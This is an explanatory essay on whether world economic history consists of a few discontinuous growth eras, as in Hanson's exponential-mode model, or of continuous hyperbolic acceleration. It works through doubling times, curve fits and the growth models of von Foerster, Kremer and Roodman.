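# Singularity-type discontinuities in history and the idea of rough equilibrium

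## What counts as a discontinuity, and what rough equilibrium means

Scholars disagree about whether the enormous changes in human societies over the past ten thousand years came mostly in a few great breaks or built up all along. The economist Robin Hanson argued for a few great breaks in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. He wrote that most innovations leave the growth rate of their era alone, while a few "exceedingly rare" ones change everything. One of these led to farming and another to industry. On his account, fire, writing, computers and plastics are ordinary innovations.

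Part of the reasoning is that large systems usually improve gradually. A tractor has thousands of parts, each relying on dozens of technologies, and even a spectacular gain in one part usually makes the whole machine only slightly better. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so its growth should be smoother still. Hanson found some support for this in estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. World output (the value of everything the world produces in a year) grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, with no short burst that anyone could trace to a particular technology.

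An invention that leaves the growth rate unchanged may still have helped to keep growth going, because a steady growth rate needs a steady supply of inventions. Hanson (1998) allowed for this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. Of the thousands of large changes the world economy has seen, he wrote, "only a handful are fundamental"; the rest were either mostly irrelevant or of a kind that would have come at about the same time in some form anyway. Writing could have mattered a great deal and still belong to the second group, if some other way of keeping records would have appeared in its place.

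### The word "singularity"

Hanson uses "singularity" for these rare breaks, when the whole economy moves to a much faster rate of growth. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the word in the literature, including accelerating change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, a shift to new forms of organisation, and progress that becomes infinite. Two of the meanings other than Hanson's cause most of the confusion.

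One sense of "singularity" comes from mathematics, where a growth curve has a singularity if it climbs towards infinity at a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses this sense, and is not sure that anyone working with such models expects the infinite value to occur. The equation stops fitting before that date. Ord also shows that growth can speed up for ever without reaching infinity at any finite date. Each of Hanson's eras has a roughly constant growth rate, which never produces an infinite total in finite time.

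The other sense ties the word to machine intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine clever enough to design better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Hanson guesses that machines able to do most human mental work would cause the next great break. But the definition concerns growth and doesn't specify a cause, and farming and industry both came without thinking machines. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* also uses the growth rate of the world economy as its measure, which excludes local improvements too small to affect the total. Of the models in Sandberg's survey, only Hanson's places several singularities in the past.

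### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. If the rate stays constant, growth is exponential, and the quantity doubles over a fixed interval called the doubling time. After *t* years at a yearly rate *g*, the quantity has grown by a factor of *e* to the power *gt*, which reaches 2 when *gt* is about 0.69. So the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by the rate, and vice versa.

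In the IEEE Spectrum article Hanson put the doubling time of world output at about 900 years for most of the past seven millennia, and at about 15 years in the industrial economy:

- 0.69 / 900 = 0.00077, or 0.077% a year
- 0.69 / 15 = 0.046, or 4.6% a year

The industrial growth rate is sixty times the farming rate. Over thirty years, a farming economy grows by a little over 2%, less than the difference between a good harvest and a bad one, while an industrial economy quadruples. Over a century, the farming economy grows by 8% and the industrial economy grows about a hundredfold.

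An era, which Hanson calls a growth mode, is a long period with one typical growth rate. During the hunting and gathering era that preceded farming, the human population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over some two million years. If that growth was fairly steady, the population doubled about every 250,000 years.

A transition counts as sudden, and so as a discontinuity, if it finishes before the old economy would have doubled once. By Hanson's reckoning, the change to farming took a few millennia, compared with an earlier doubling time of a quarter of a million years. The change to industry took a few centuries, compared with a doubling time of 900 years under farming. Both were sudden by this measure, though neither would have seemed abrupt to the people living through it.

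### What a series can do after a disturbance

Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and grows by 2% a year, and then a war destroys a tenth of its output. Without the war, output would have reached about 149 after twenty years and about 725 after a hundred. After the war, three things can happen.

The economy may grow unusually fast for a while and rejoin its old path, so that output after twenty years is 149, as if there had been no war. This is a temporary dip. Growth may instead resume at the old 2% from the lower starting point, which is a lasting change in the level of output. Output is then about 134 after twenty years and 652 after a hundred, always a tenth below the old path. Or the war may also damage whatever was driving growth, which lastingly lowers the growth rate to 1% a year. Output is then about 110 after twenty years and 243 after a hundred, when it is two-thirds below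 the old path. On a chart whose vertical axis rises by equal multiples, steady growth is a straight line, and the three cases look like a notch, a step down to a parallel line, and a bend.

A discontinuity is an event or short transition after which a society's growth rate, or the rules by which it works, stay different. When growth is the measure, only a lasting change in the growth rate counts. A large disturbance, such as a plague or a war, that leaves the underlying rules unchanged is a shock, even if the society never recovers what it lost. A collapse that permanently slowed growth would be a discontinuity, though not a singularity in Hanson's sense.

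The difficulty lies in the word "lastingly". Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015), in *Inflation and Activity*, sorted 122 recessions in 23 advanced economies into much the same three classes. They extended the trend from before each recession, lowered it to allow for the general slowdown in growth since the 1960s, and measured the gap between trend and actual output from three to seven years after the recession ended. About two-thirds of the recessions left output below that trend, and in about half of those cases the gap was still widening.

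Taken literally, that would make about a third of ordinary recessions discontinuities, which is too broad for a term meant to pick out changes like the rise of farming and industry. A gap that widens over four years may also stop widening in the fifth. And the pattern doesn't prove that the recession caused the gap. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, people who expect slower growth may cut their spending and so cause the recession.

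Tropical cyclones give a cleaner case, because where and when they strike is largely random. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, compared countries' growth before and after storms between 1950 and 2008. Twenty years after a storm in the most severe tenth, income per person was 7.4% lower than it would otherwise have been. Growth ran slightly below normal for some fifteen years, then returned to normal without making up the lost income. Ten years after the storm, an observer would have seen a lower growth rate. After twenty years, the observer would have recognized a shock, because growth was normal but income was still at a lower level.

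The wait is much longer for slow-growing economies, such as those of the ancient world, where a real change in the growth rate would take several centuries to detect. If growth in a farming society doubled from 0.077% to 0.154% a year, output after a century would be about 8% higher than without the change, and a single epidemic could hide that difference.

### Three meanings of rough equilibrium

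Rough equilibrium is the claim that, between discontinuities, societies stay near a settled pattern and return to it after shocks. The term has no standard definition, and the settled pattern can be a level, a rate of growth or a set of rules.

In everyday use, equilibrium means a return to a level, and economists have long applied this idea to booms and slumps. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena trace its history through the twentieth century in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, who set out in the 1940s to measure American business cycles, knew the idea of departures from "a normal state of trade" but refused to base their measurements on it, because nobody can observe a normal state. Milton Friedman later compared the economy to a string stretched along the underside of a board and plucked downwards at random. A harder pluck leads to a bigger recovery, and the string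 always returns to the board. In most later models, the economy returns to a growing trend, as if the board sloped upwards.

The opposing idea, hysteresis, is that the level an economy reaches depends on the shocks it has been through. For example, a young worker who misses years of experience in a slump may never make them up. Cerra and colleagues see plenty of evidence that the effects of recessions persist for years. That counts against rough equilibrium as a return to the old level, at least for modern economies, but growth may still return to its old rate.

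The best-known equilibrium of the pre-industrial world is the Malthusian economy, named after Thomas Malthus, an English economist of around 1800, in which higher income raises population until income per person falls back. Suppose a village of 1,000 people learns to get a tenth more food from the same fields. At first everyone eats better, more children survive, and the village grows. But because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the last, and food per person shrinks until it is only enough to keep the population steady. The village now has 1,100 people or somewhat more, about as poor as their grandparents were. After a plague, the survivors have more land each and live better until their numbers recover. Living standards keep returning to the same level, while lasting improvements in technique lead to a larger population. For this reason Hanson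 treats population as a fair measure of humanity's productive abilities until the last century or two, when wealth began to grow faster than population.

A constant growth rate is a different kind of steadiness. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes growth as roughly constant since 1900, although much faster than in earlier history. Economists may call such an economy steady, but it keeps getting larger. Hanson counts seven doublings of the economy in the farming era, which made it 128 times larger by the end. The number of people, the area of ploughed land and the size of the largest towns all changed over those millennia.

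Rough equilibrium can also mean that rules and institutions stay the same, such as how people get their food, who may own land, how rulers raise taxes, and whether higher income leads to larger families. Hanson refers to this in his IEEE Spectrum article when he writes of an era's "basic nature", which includes its growth rate. The closest of the nine meanings Sandberg lists is the phase transition, a shift to new forms of organisation, such as the joining of single cells into many-celled bodies. This sense of equilibrium is the hardest to measure because historians have no yearly data series for rules and institutions.

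An economy can be in one of the three kinds of equilibrium without being in the others, so evidence for one is weak evidence for another. A country that never makes up its cyclone losses does not return to its old level, but it may still grow at its old rate under its old laws. In the Malthusian village, income per person returns to its old level while the population settles at a new size. A kingdom can replace its legal code or its religion without any visible change in the growth of output. In the most awkward case, a single unchanging process makes an economy's growth rate climb century after century, so the rate is never stable even though the rules are.

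### Rival pictures of the long run

In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky takes it as undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the Industrial Revolution than in the much longer ages of foraging and farming. The dispute is over how the world got from slow growth to fast growth.

Hanson describes history as a few eras of steady growth separated by rare discontinuities, and he has fitted a formal model to this view. If this is right, the growth rate within the farming era should show no lasting upward trend. Apart from shocks, farming societies would have grown at about the same rate in 3000 BC as in AD 1000.

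The main alternative is continuous acceleration, or hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy and there are no separate eras. More people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output feeds more people. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to population in 1960, and Michael Kremer gave it an economic basis in 1993. David Roodman, who took up the same line of work for Coefficient Giving, credits Hanson as the first to look at output instead of population over so long a span. If growth is hyperbolic, it should already have been speeding up during the farming era, and the Industrial Revolution is when the curve became too steep to overlook. Karnofsky leans towards acceleration but calls the fit ambiguous, and allows that perfect information might show acceleration in some periods and distinct eras in others.

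Changes may also come in all sizes, with farming and industry merely the largest. Their sizes would then have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the few largest make up much of the total. Hanson's view requires a gap between the handful of fundamental changes and everything else. This distribution would have no such gap, so the number of "great" discontinuities would depend on where a historian drew the line.

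Several authors have tried to settle the matter by listing history's turning points and measuring the intervals between them. Sandberg is wary of such lists because recent events are better recorded and seem more dramatic, and because a compiler can unintentionally pick dates that suit a theory. The survey includes Gerald Hawkins's equation for the dates of "mindsteps", or basic shifts in human thinking. The equation is based on five data points, and its dates get closer together as they approach 2053.

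## World output modelled as a few eras of steady growth

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* fits curves made of a few steadily growing parts to estimates of world output going back two million years. It takes the dates of the eras from these curves rather than from a hand-picked list of turning points. Other writers had sketched exponential curves beside population charts, but Hanson knew of no one who had formally fitted such a model. The figures below come from the version dated 3 May 2000. Hanson revised the paper again in October, and the abstract for the later version reports the same two kinds of fit.

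### The output series

Nobody measured world output in the Bronze Age, so Hanson relied mainly on estimates by the economist Brad De Long. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long 1998) multiplies estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. For 1820 onwards, De Long took incomes from Maddison. For earlier dates, he used a pattern in Maddison's data. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, an extra $1,165 of yearly income per person, in 1990 prices, went with population growth one percentage point higher. If the same relation held in earlier times, as it should in a Malthusian economy, he could infer income per person from the rate of population growth.

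The incomes De Long worked out in this way rise only from $93 a year in 10,000 BC to $138 in 1500, while population grows from 4 million to 425 million. So for the whole farming era, the output series is a population series with a small correction for income, and it is only as reliable as the ancient population figures. De Long's method also lowers income when population growth slows, so a slowdown reduces output growth through both population and income. His population figure is 360 million for both 1200 and 1300, yet his estimate of output falls by 14% between those dates.

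In a second adjustment, De Long multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by four, because he estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He in effect calls this choice "somewhat arbitrary". World output rises 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the multiplier and 59-fold without it. Hanson used the series with the multiplier, which puts his industrial growth rates on the high side but does not affect his farming rates.

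Hanson replaced De Long's three earliest figures, which rested on forty-year-old guesses, with two based on genetic studies: about 10,000 people at 2,000,000 BC and about half a million at 750,000 BC. That left him with 54 data points, of which only two fall before 10,000 BC and about a third date from 1800 or later.

### A sum of four exponentials

The simplest way to combine several eras is to add together one term for each. Each term has its own starting size and grows forever at its own constant rate. A large, slow-growing term dominates at first, until a faster one that started out tiny overtakes it. From then on, the total grows at roughly the faster rate.

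Hanson chose the sizes and rates by least squares. He took the difference between the logarithms of the model's output and the estimated output at each date, then looked for the values that minimized the sum of the squared differences. Using logarithms makes a 10% miss count the same at any date. This matters because output rose more than ten-million-fold over the period, so in plain dollars a 1% miss in 2000 would be larger than the entire economy of ancient Rome.

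Four terms gave an average error that Hanson puts at 1.8%. A second model, which joins three terms in a more flexible way, gave 1.7%. The best simple hyperbola, the curve of continuous acceleration, gave 10% and went to infinity in 2004. (It also had fewer adjustable numbers.)

These percentages make sense if they are averages of the *squared* errors in logarithms. They can't be the typical distance between the curve and the estimates. Between AD 1 and 1300 De Long's output grows by a factor of 1.7, while a farming term that doubles every 909 years grows by a factor of 2.7, so no such curve can pass within 2% of both points. An average squared error of 0.017 corresponds to a typical miss of about 13%, and the hyperbola's 0.10 to about a third. The hyperbola still does worse, but its typical miss is two or three times as large, not six times as large like its published percentage.

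| Era | Doubling time, four-term sum | Begins to dominate | Doubling time, three joined terms | Begins to dominate | Joining power *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| (no name) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

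The term with a 58-year doubling time takes over in 1730 and gives way in 1903. It has no obvious meaning, and Hanson labelled it only with question marks. He suspected it was there to make the change in growth rate more gradual, and the arithmetic supports this. If two terms are simply added, nearly all of the switch from an 860-year to a 15-year doubling time happens within about a century. Growth in De Long's series picked up over a much longer period, so a plain sum needs an extra term. Leaving it out made the fit visibly much worse.

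Hanson preferred to change how the terms combine, though the extra term could also be treated as a real era, perhaps an age of commerce before the age of factories. That would raise the number of discontinuities since 1700 from one to two, and history would no longer divide neatly into hunting, farming and industry.

### Joining the eras more flexibly

The second model borrows a formula with which economists combine inputs, such as labour and machinery, that can partly replace each other. They call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution form. If *x* is the old part of the economy and *y* the new part, total output is

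C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With *a* = 1 this is the plain sum again. When *a* is very large, C equals the larger of the two parts, and growth jumps from the old rate to the new one when *y* overtakes *x*. When *a* is below 1, the change is slow. Hanson reads a high *a* as a sign that old and new compete, and a low *a* that they help each other. Farmers and hunters fit the first case, since they wanted the same land and labour. Farming and industry were more complementary, because better farming freed workers for factories and farms adopted industrial techniques.

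To see how fast total output grows, suppose *x* grows at the rate g_x and *y* at the faster rate g_y. Then x^a grows at a times g_x, and y^a at a times g_y. Their sum grows at the average of those two rates, weighted by size. Raising the sum to the power 1/a divides its growth rate by a, which cancels the a's:

growth of C = (x^a · g_x + y^a · g_y) / (x^a + y^a)

The total growth rate is an average of the old rate and the new one, with weights x^a and y^a. The weight shifts over time from almost entirely on the old rate to almost entirely on the new one. A term "begins to dominate" on the date when the weights are equal.

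The same formula gives the length of the transition. The ratio of the new weight to the old is (y/x)^a, which grows at the rate a(g_y − g_x). When the new rate has 10% of the weight the ratio is 1 to 9, and when it has 90% the ratio is 9 to 1. The ratio therefore has to grow 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, so the time needed is 4.39 / (a(g_y − g_x)):

- farming: 4.39 / (2.4 × 0.00076) = about 2,400 years
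- industry: 4.39 / (0.094 × 0.109) = about 430 years

The change to farming would run from about 6060 BC to 3650 BC, and the change to industry from about 1806 to 2234.

The transition to farming easily finished within one doubling of the old economy, since it took 2,400 years, about 1% of the hunting era's doubling time of 224,000 years. The transition to industry took 430 years, nearly half of the farming era's doubling time of 909 years. Measured from 1% of the weight to 99%, it took about 895 years and only just fits within one doubling. The four-term sum gives a shorter transition of some 260 years, with the growth rate moving from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the farming and industrial rates from about 1700 to 1960. On either fit the change was quick compared with what came before, though the margin for industry depends a good deal on the choice of curve.

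Hanson calls the transition to farming sharp and the transition to industry smooth, although the second was much shorter, because he measures each against the doubling time of the new economy. Farming output could double fewer than three times during the 2,400-year transition to farming. The transition to industry took 430 years, long enough for industrial output to double 68 times at a doubling time of 6.3 years.

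Hanson later seems to have changed his mind about the transition to farming. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* proposes that growth sped up smoothly from around 100,000 years ago to nearly full farming speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. The transition would then have taken some 95,000 years, forty times as long as in the curve he fitted in 2000, but still less time than the hunting economy took to double. The earlier fit could hardly rule this out, because it has only a handful of data points near the transition and none between 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC.

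### An industrial era that begins in 2020

The joined model removes the 58-year term, but it implies that in 2000 the world had not yet reached the midpoint of its move to industry, and that growth would keep speeding up until output doubled every 6.3 years.

The computer scientist Hal Finney raised this as soon as an early draft appeared. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Finney (2000) at first took the date, which was 2019 in that draft, for a typing error. He asked whether the world's farms could still outweigh its factories, and doubted that industry could keep up a 6.3-year doubling. Hanson (2000) replied in the same thread that the growth rate in the middle of a transition is only half of what it will be at the end, so the model implied a doubling time of 15 years over the previous half-century. This arithmetic is right, because with equal weights growth is half of 11% a year,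 and it was a little lower in the decades before.

But under this defence the model predicts faster growth after 2000, and that has not happened. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), while the joined curve has it growing about 2.7-fold. Part of the gap could come from new kinds of goods, which De Long's series counts and ordinary statistics mostly miss. Adding De Long's allowance for new goods, at its average pace since 1800, raises the actual increase to about 2.3-fold, which is still below the curve.

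Hanson's estimate of the industrial growth rate also changed. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) still had the world slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, but the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article gave 15 years. The longer doubling time makes the transitions to farming and to industry look less alike. With 6.3 years, industry grows 144 times as fast as farming, and farming 246 times as fast as hunting. With 15 years, the first figure drops to about 60. Hanson's forecast of a further, much faster era draws on the similarity between such figures.

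Hanson also refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much output would grow over the next hundred years. The four-term sum predicted a 35-fold increase, compared with 37-fold in the series. The joined model predicted only a 22-fold increase, because with less data its midpoint for industry moved from 2020 to 2060. Its estimate of the final doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that such models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

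Somewhat awkwardly, the model with the meaningless term made the better forecast, but Hanson still preferred the joined one. The test is also less demanding than it looks, because he chose the form of both models after seeing the twentieth century. The target of 37 also depends on De Long's multiplier. In the series without it, output grew only about 19-fold between 1900 and 2000.

### How steady the eras were

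The fit assumes steady growth within each era, and the question is how badly the data depart from it.

In the farming era, the output estimates depart quite a lot from steady growth. Hanson noticed that his largest errors came from swings lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which neither model explains. In De Long's series, output doubled in about 650 years during the last millennium BC. Growth then slowed, and at the average pace from AD 1 to 1300, a doubling would have taken more than 1,600 years. The fitted doubling time of 909 years is an average over stretches like these. De Long's double counting of slow population growth exaggerates the swings but didn't create them, because his population figures slow down too.

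A curve fitted by least squares runs through the middle of its data whatever caused the swings, so the estimates would lie on both sides of it even if nothing were pulling the economy back. Someone who believes in rough equilibrium can read the swings as shocks from which the economy returned to its trend, and that may be right, but estimates on both sides of the curve are not enough to establish it.

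In the online discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman makes the more technical objection that any curve "fits" if an error term can absorb whatever is left over, so a modeller has to specify how the errors should behave. If they are supposed to be random and independent but stay on the same side of the curve for several dates in a row, the curve may have the wrong shape. Hanson's paper doesn't test for this. Swings lasting many centuries, in data spaced about a century apart, are the sort of pattern that would fail such a test. A small difference in average error is therefore a poor reason for choosing between models, though this doesn't show that a rival curve is right.

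There is almost no data for testing whether growth was steady in the hunting era. Hanson's two early figures and the one for 10,000 BC imply doubling times of about 221,000 and 247,000 years, which are close to constant. But three points can't show much about two million years, and the middle one is a rough estimate for a half-million-year span, which Hanson dated to the centre of that span. The draft that Finney read shows how much the results for this era depend on such choices. It still used De Long's older figures, which began at one million BC, and the joined model needed two hunting eras to fit them, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. Replacing three data points with two merged those eras into one. The farming and industrial doubling times were almost the same in both drafts, at 908 or 909 years and 6.3 years, so they don't depend on the figures for the deep past.

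Garfinkel, who is sympathetic to the idea of distinct eras, calls three eras of exponential growth the neatest alternative to continuous acceleration, but doubts that history was so neat. Growth before farming may have depended more on climate and human evolution than on anything resembling an economy. He mentions that each era may have started with a burst of growth and then slowed down until the next breakthrough. He thinks it most likely, though, that growth in each era had no clear pattern, only a rough ceiling on its rate. Farming and industry would then have raised that ceiling. Their arrivals would still be discontinuities, but there would be no typical growth rate within each era to return to.

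### Few fundamental changes

Hanson's claim that only a handful of changes were fundamental, and that the rest were irrelevant or bound to come anyway, follows from how the model works. The model describes two million years with eight adjustable numbers. These are either a size and a rate for each of four terms, or a size and a rate for each of three terms plus two powers that join the terms. It has no term for writing, iron, the Roman Empire or the printing press.

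The fit can support only a weaker claim, that few changes had a large and lasting effect on the growth *rate*. Its typical error is 13%, so an invention that caused a single, permanent 10% rise in world output would be undetectable, even though that rise equals more than a century of ordinary farming growth. We also can't infer from the fit whether something else would have taken the place of writing, because it describes only the history that happened.

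Roodman shows how predetermined history would be if the equations were literally true. Every term grows at its own rate from the start, so nothing new happens in 4856 BC or in 1730. A revolution is just the moment when one term gets big enough to notice. On this reading, the growth processes behind farming and industry were already at work in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and took different lengths of time to become noticeable because they began at different sizes.

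For farming, a milder form of this is plausible. When the farming rate has a tenth of the weight in the joined model, the farming part is about 40% as large as the hunting part. Those parts could be two ways of life existing side by side, and Hanson cites evidence that farming populations grew exponentially for several millennia before they dominated. This interpretation fails for industry. With *a* as low as 0.094, the industrial rate reaches a tenth of the weight when *y* is only about one fourteen-billionth of *x*. That happens around 1806, when by De Long's figures the whole world produced enough to keep roughly two billion people at subsistence. If *y* were the industrial economy, it would have been worth less than one person's subsistence. So *y* can't be the output of factories, and nothing in the model answers Finney's comparison of farms with factories. The formula describes a growth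 rate that rose slowly, but doesn't identify what was rising inside the economy.

Hanson also offered a less literal reading, in which a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, each period may bring a chance of discovering a faster way, with more chances in a larger economy. In either case, industry need not have existed in miniature since the Stone Age, though its arrival would still have been roughly predictable from the size of the economy. But the fitted equations include neither mechanism. As Roodman says, episodic models lack a compact theory in which the state of the economy itself produces the episodes.

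To identify the new growth process, Hanson looked for something that was already growing at the industrial rate before the economy as a whole did. He found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He suggested that the fundamental change might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, in place of the older spread of seeds and tools from neighbour to neighbour. He considered the evidence weak, and the match does depend on which measure of science one uses. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so some measure would fit almost any industrial doubling time in that range.

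## World output modelled as continuous acceleration

Models of continuous acceleration include a reason for growth to speed up, which Hanson's equations lack. The feedback between people and ideas strengthens as the economy grows, so a single rule could cover both the Stone Age and the twentieth century.

### Von Foerster's curve

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering most of the past two thousand years. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, give the population in year *t* as 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − *t*) to the power 0.99. As 0.99 is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, when the formula gives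 infinity. The choice of day was a joke; 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to Yakovenko (2025) in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

The curve stayed close to the actual world population for a while. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, thirty years after the article, when there were 5.3 billion. For 2023 it gives 47 billion, but the actual figure was 8.06 billion.

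Von Foerster and his colleagues also had a reason to expect growth to speed up. If two separate peoples each grow by 1% a year, their combined population grows by 1% a year, whether or not they ever meet. Steady growth therefore doesn't require people to affect one another. But people compete for land, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. The size of the population then affects the growth rate, because it determines how many such contacts there can be.

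### The acceleration equation

Let *y* be population or output and *g* its yearly growth rate. Continuous acceleration says that

g = s · y^B

The number *s* sets the overall pace, and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B = 0, y^B is always 1, so growth is steady at the rate *s*. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast if B = 1, and 46% faster if B = 0.55.

If *B* is above 0, *y* reaches infinity in a finite time, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. With *B* = 0.55, that fraction is 68%. Starting from growth of 0.1% a year, the first doubling takes 576 years, the next 394, then 269, then 184. Infinitely many doublings follow, but all of them together take only about 1,800 years.

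A little calculus gives the total directly. The quantity y^(−B) changes each year by −B · y^(−B) · g. Putting in s · y^B for *g* leaves −B · s, which is a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line and reaches zero after y^(−B) / (B · s) years, and at that moment *y* is infinite. Since s · y^B is today's growth rate, the time left is

1 / (B · g)

With B = 0.55 and g = 0.1%, that is 1 / (0.55 × 0.001), or 1,818 years. Whenever half of the remaining time has gone, the growth rate has doubled:

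| Years left | Growth per year | Output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,818 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 909 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 455 | 0.4% | 12 |
| 227 | 0.8% | 44 |
| 114 | 1.6% | 155 |
| 57 | 3.2% | 545 |

Three-quarters of the time passes before growth reaches 0.4% a year, and almost all of the increase comes at the end. Someone looking back from the date in the last row could easily mistake the final two centuries for a revolution, although the rule never changed. A smaller *B* only delays the point at which output becomes infinite. With *B* = 0.1 and the same starting growth, that happens after 10,000 years.

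The infinity depends on treating time as continuous. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) compares equations of this kind with versions that advance one step at a time. The stepwise versions also grow explosively, but their values are finite at every date. Real inventions take time to spread, so the stepwise versions are more realistic. They rule out a literal infinity, though an economy can still become enormous.

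### Kremer's mechanism

Von Foerster's group had no economic theory to explain its equation. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He started from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to population.

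The other half of the argument is the Malthusian economy, in which better technology eventually supports more people instead of making people richer. The number of extra people depends on land's share of production. On Kremer's generous estimate of one third, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. Population growth is then proportional to the growth of technology, which is proportional to population, so B = 1 in the equation above.

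The exact value of *B* depends on how inventions are assumed to improve technology. If each invention adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, *B* for population drops to about two-thirds. Growth still accelerates because *B* remains above zero.

### Kremer's test

Kremer tested the theory on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, which give 37 growth rates. Growth was 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.03. If technology improved at a rate unrelated to population, a larger population should not grow any faster. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

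That last figure overstates how well the theory fits, because the calculation gives a decade as much weight as a far longer period, and the fast-growing twentieth century dominates the result. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, the line accounted for 62% of the variation, with nearly the same slope. Kremer also concedes that a growth rate rising exponentially with the calendar year could, at some rates of increase, explain the data as well as population does. He prefers population because few economic quantities grew that way for so long.

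When Kremer estimated *B* from the data, the weighted estimates were 1.03 with the full series and 1.22 with the series cut off in 1960. The unweighted estimates were 1.43 and 0.91, respectively. A range of values fits the data almost equally well, and Kremer advises taking these estimates "with a grain of salt".

In Kremer's long-run averages, population growth was already speeding up before industry, which bears on whether history divides into distinct eras. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then to AD 1, and by 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. The last increase is the important one because it falls entirely within the farming era. But it depends heavily on the estimate of 170 million people in AD 1. If the true figure was 50% higher, the two later rates become 0.042% and 0.047%, and nearly all of the acceleration between them disappears.

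Places that lost contact with each other provide further support for the mechanism. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By 1500, the regions with more land, and therefore roughly those with larger early populations, had more advanced technology. The Old World came first, then the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia. Tasmania lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

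The equation does much worse at predicting the size of these differences in population density. To reproduce the Old World's 4.85 people per square kilometre, Kremer had to assume that population had an effect about six times stronger than in the regression. Even then, the equation predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, compared with an estimate of 0.36. Differences in land quality may explain part of this gap. A larger population could also produce more inventions without growth following one smooth curve.

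### What correlated errors reveal

A run of errors on the same side suggests that a curve has the wrong shape. If a curve flattens out in 1950 while the actual population keeps climbing, every later error is positive. Kremer checked for this with the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is about 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and lower when they tend to fall on the same side. In the full sample it was 1.10, or 0.84 with the weighting. Kremer thought the cause might be a break in the relationship at 200 BC. Allowing for that break and another in 1970 raised the statistic to 1.73. The earlier break is suspicious because it could reflect a change in sources. Population figures before 200 BC come from archaeology, while later ones come mainly from written records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Kremer also found a break in 1800 when the series ended in 1960, but not in the full series.

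Roodman identified a deeper problem with these errors. A plague leaves fewer people, who have fewer ideas, so growth stays lower even after the decade in which it strikes. Kremer's regression attaches a separate random error to each interval and leaves out these later effects. As a result, applying its equation for five years of growth twice doesn't give its equation for ten years.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

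Roodman's remedy was to borrow the mathematics that financial economists use to model share prices. In his model, output follows the acceleration equation, less a small constant rate of decay. Random shocks occur at every moment and affect all later growth, so the model predicts a range of possible histories, with a probability for each part of the range.

The economic reasoning resembles Kremer's, but it applies to output. Roodman illustrates it with an example in a plain-language account published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double them all. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy can then invest four times as much in the next generation,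 which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

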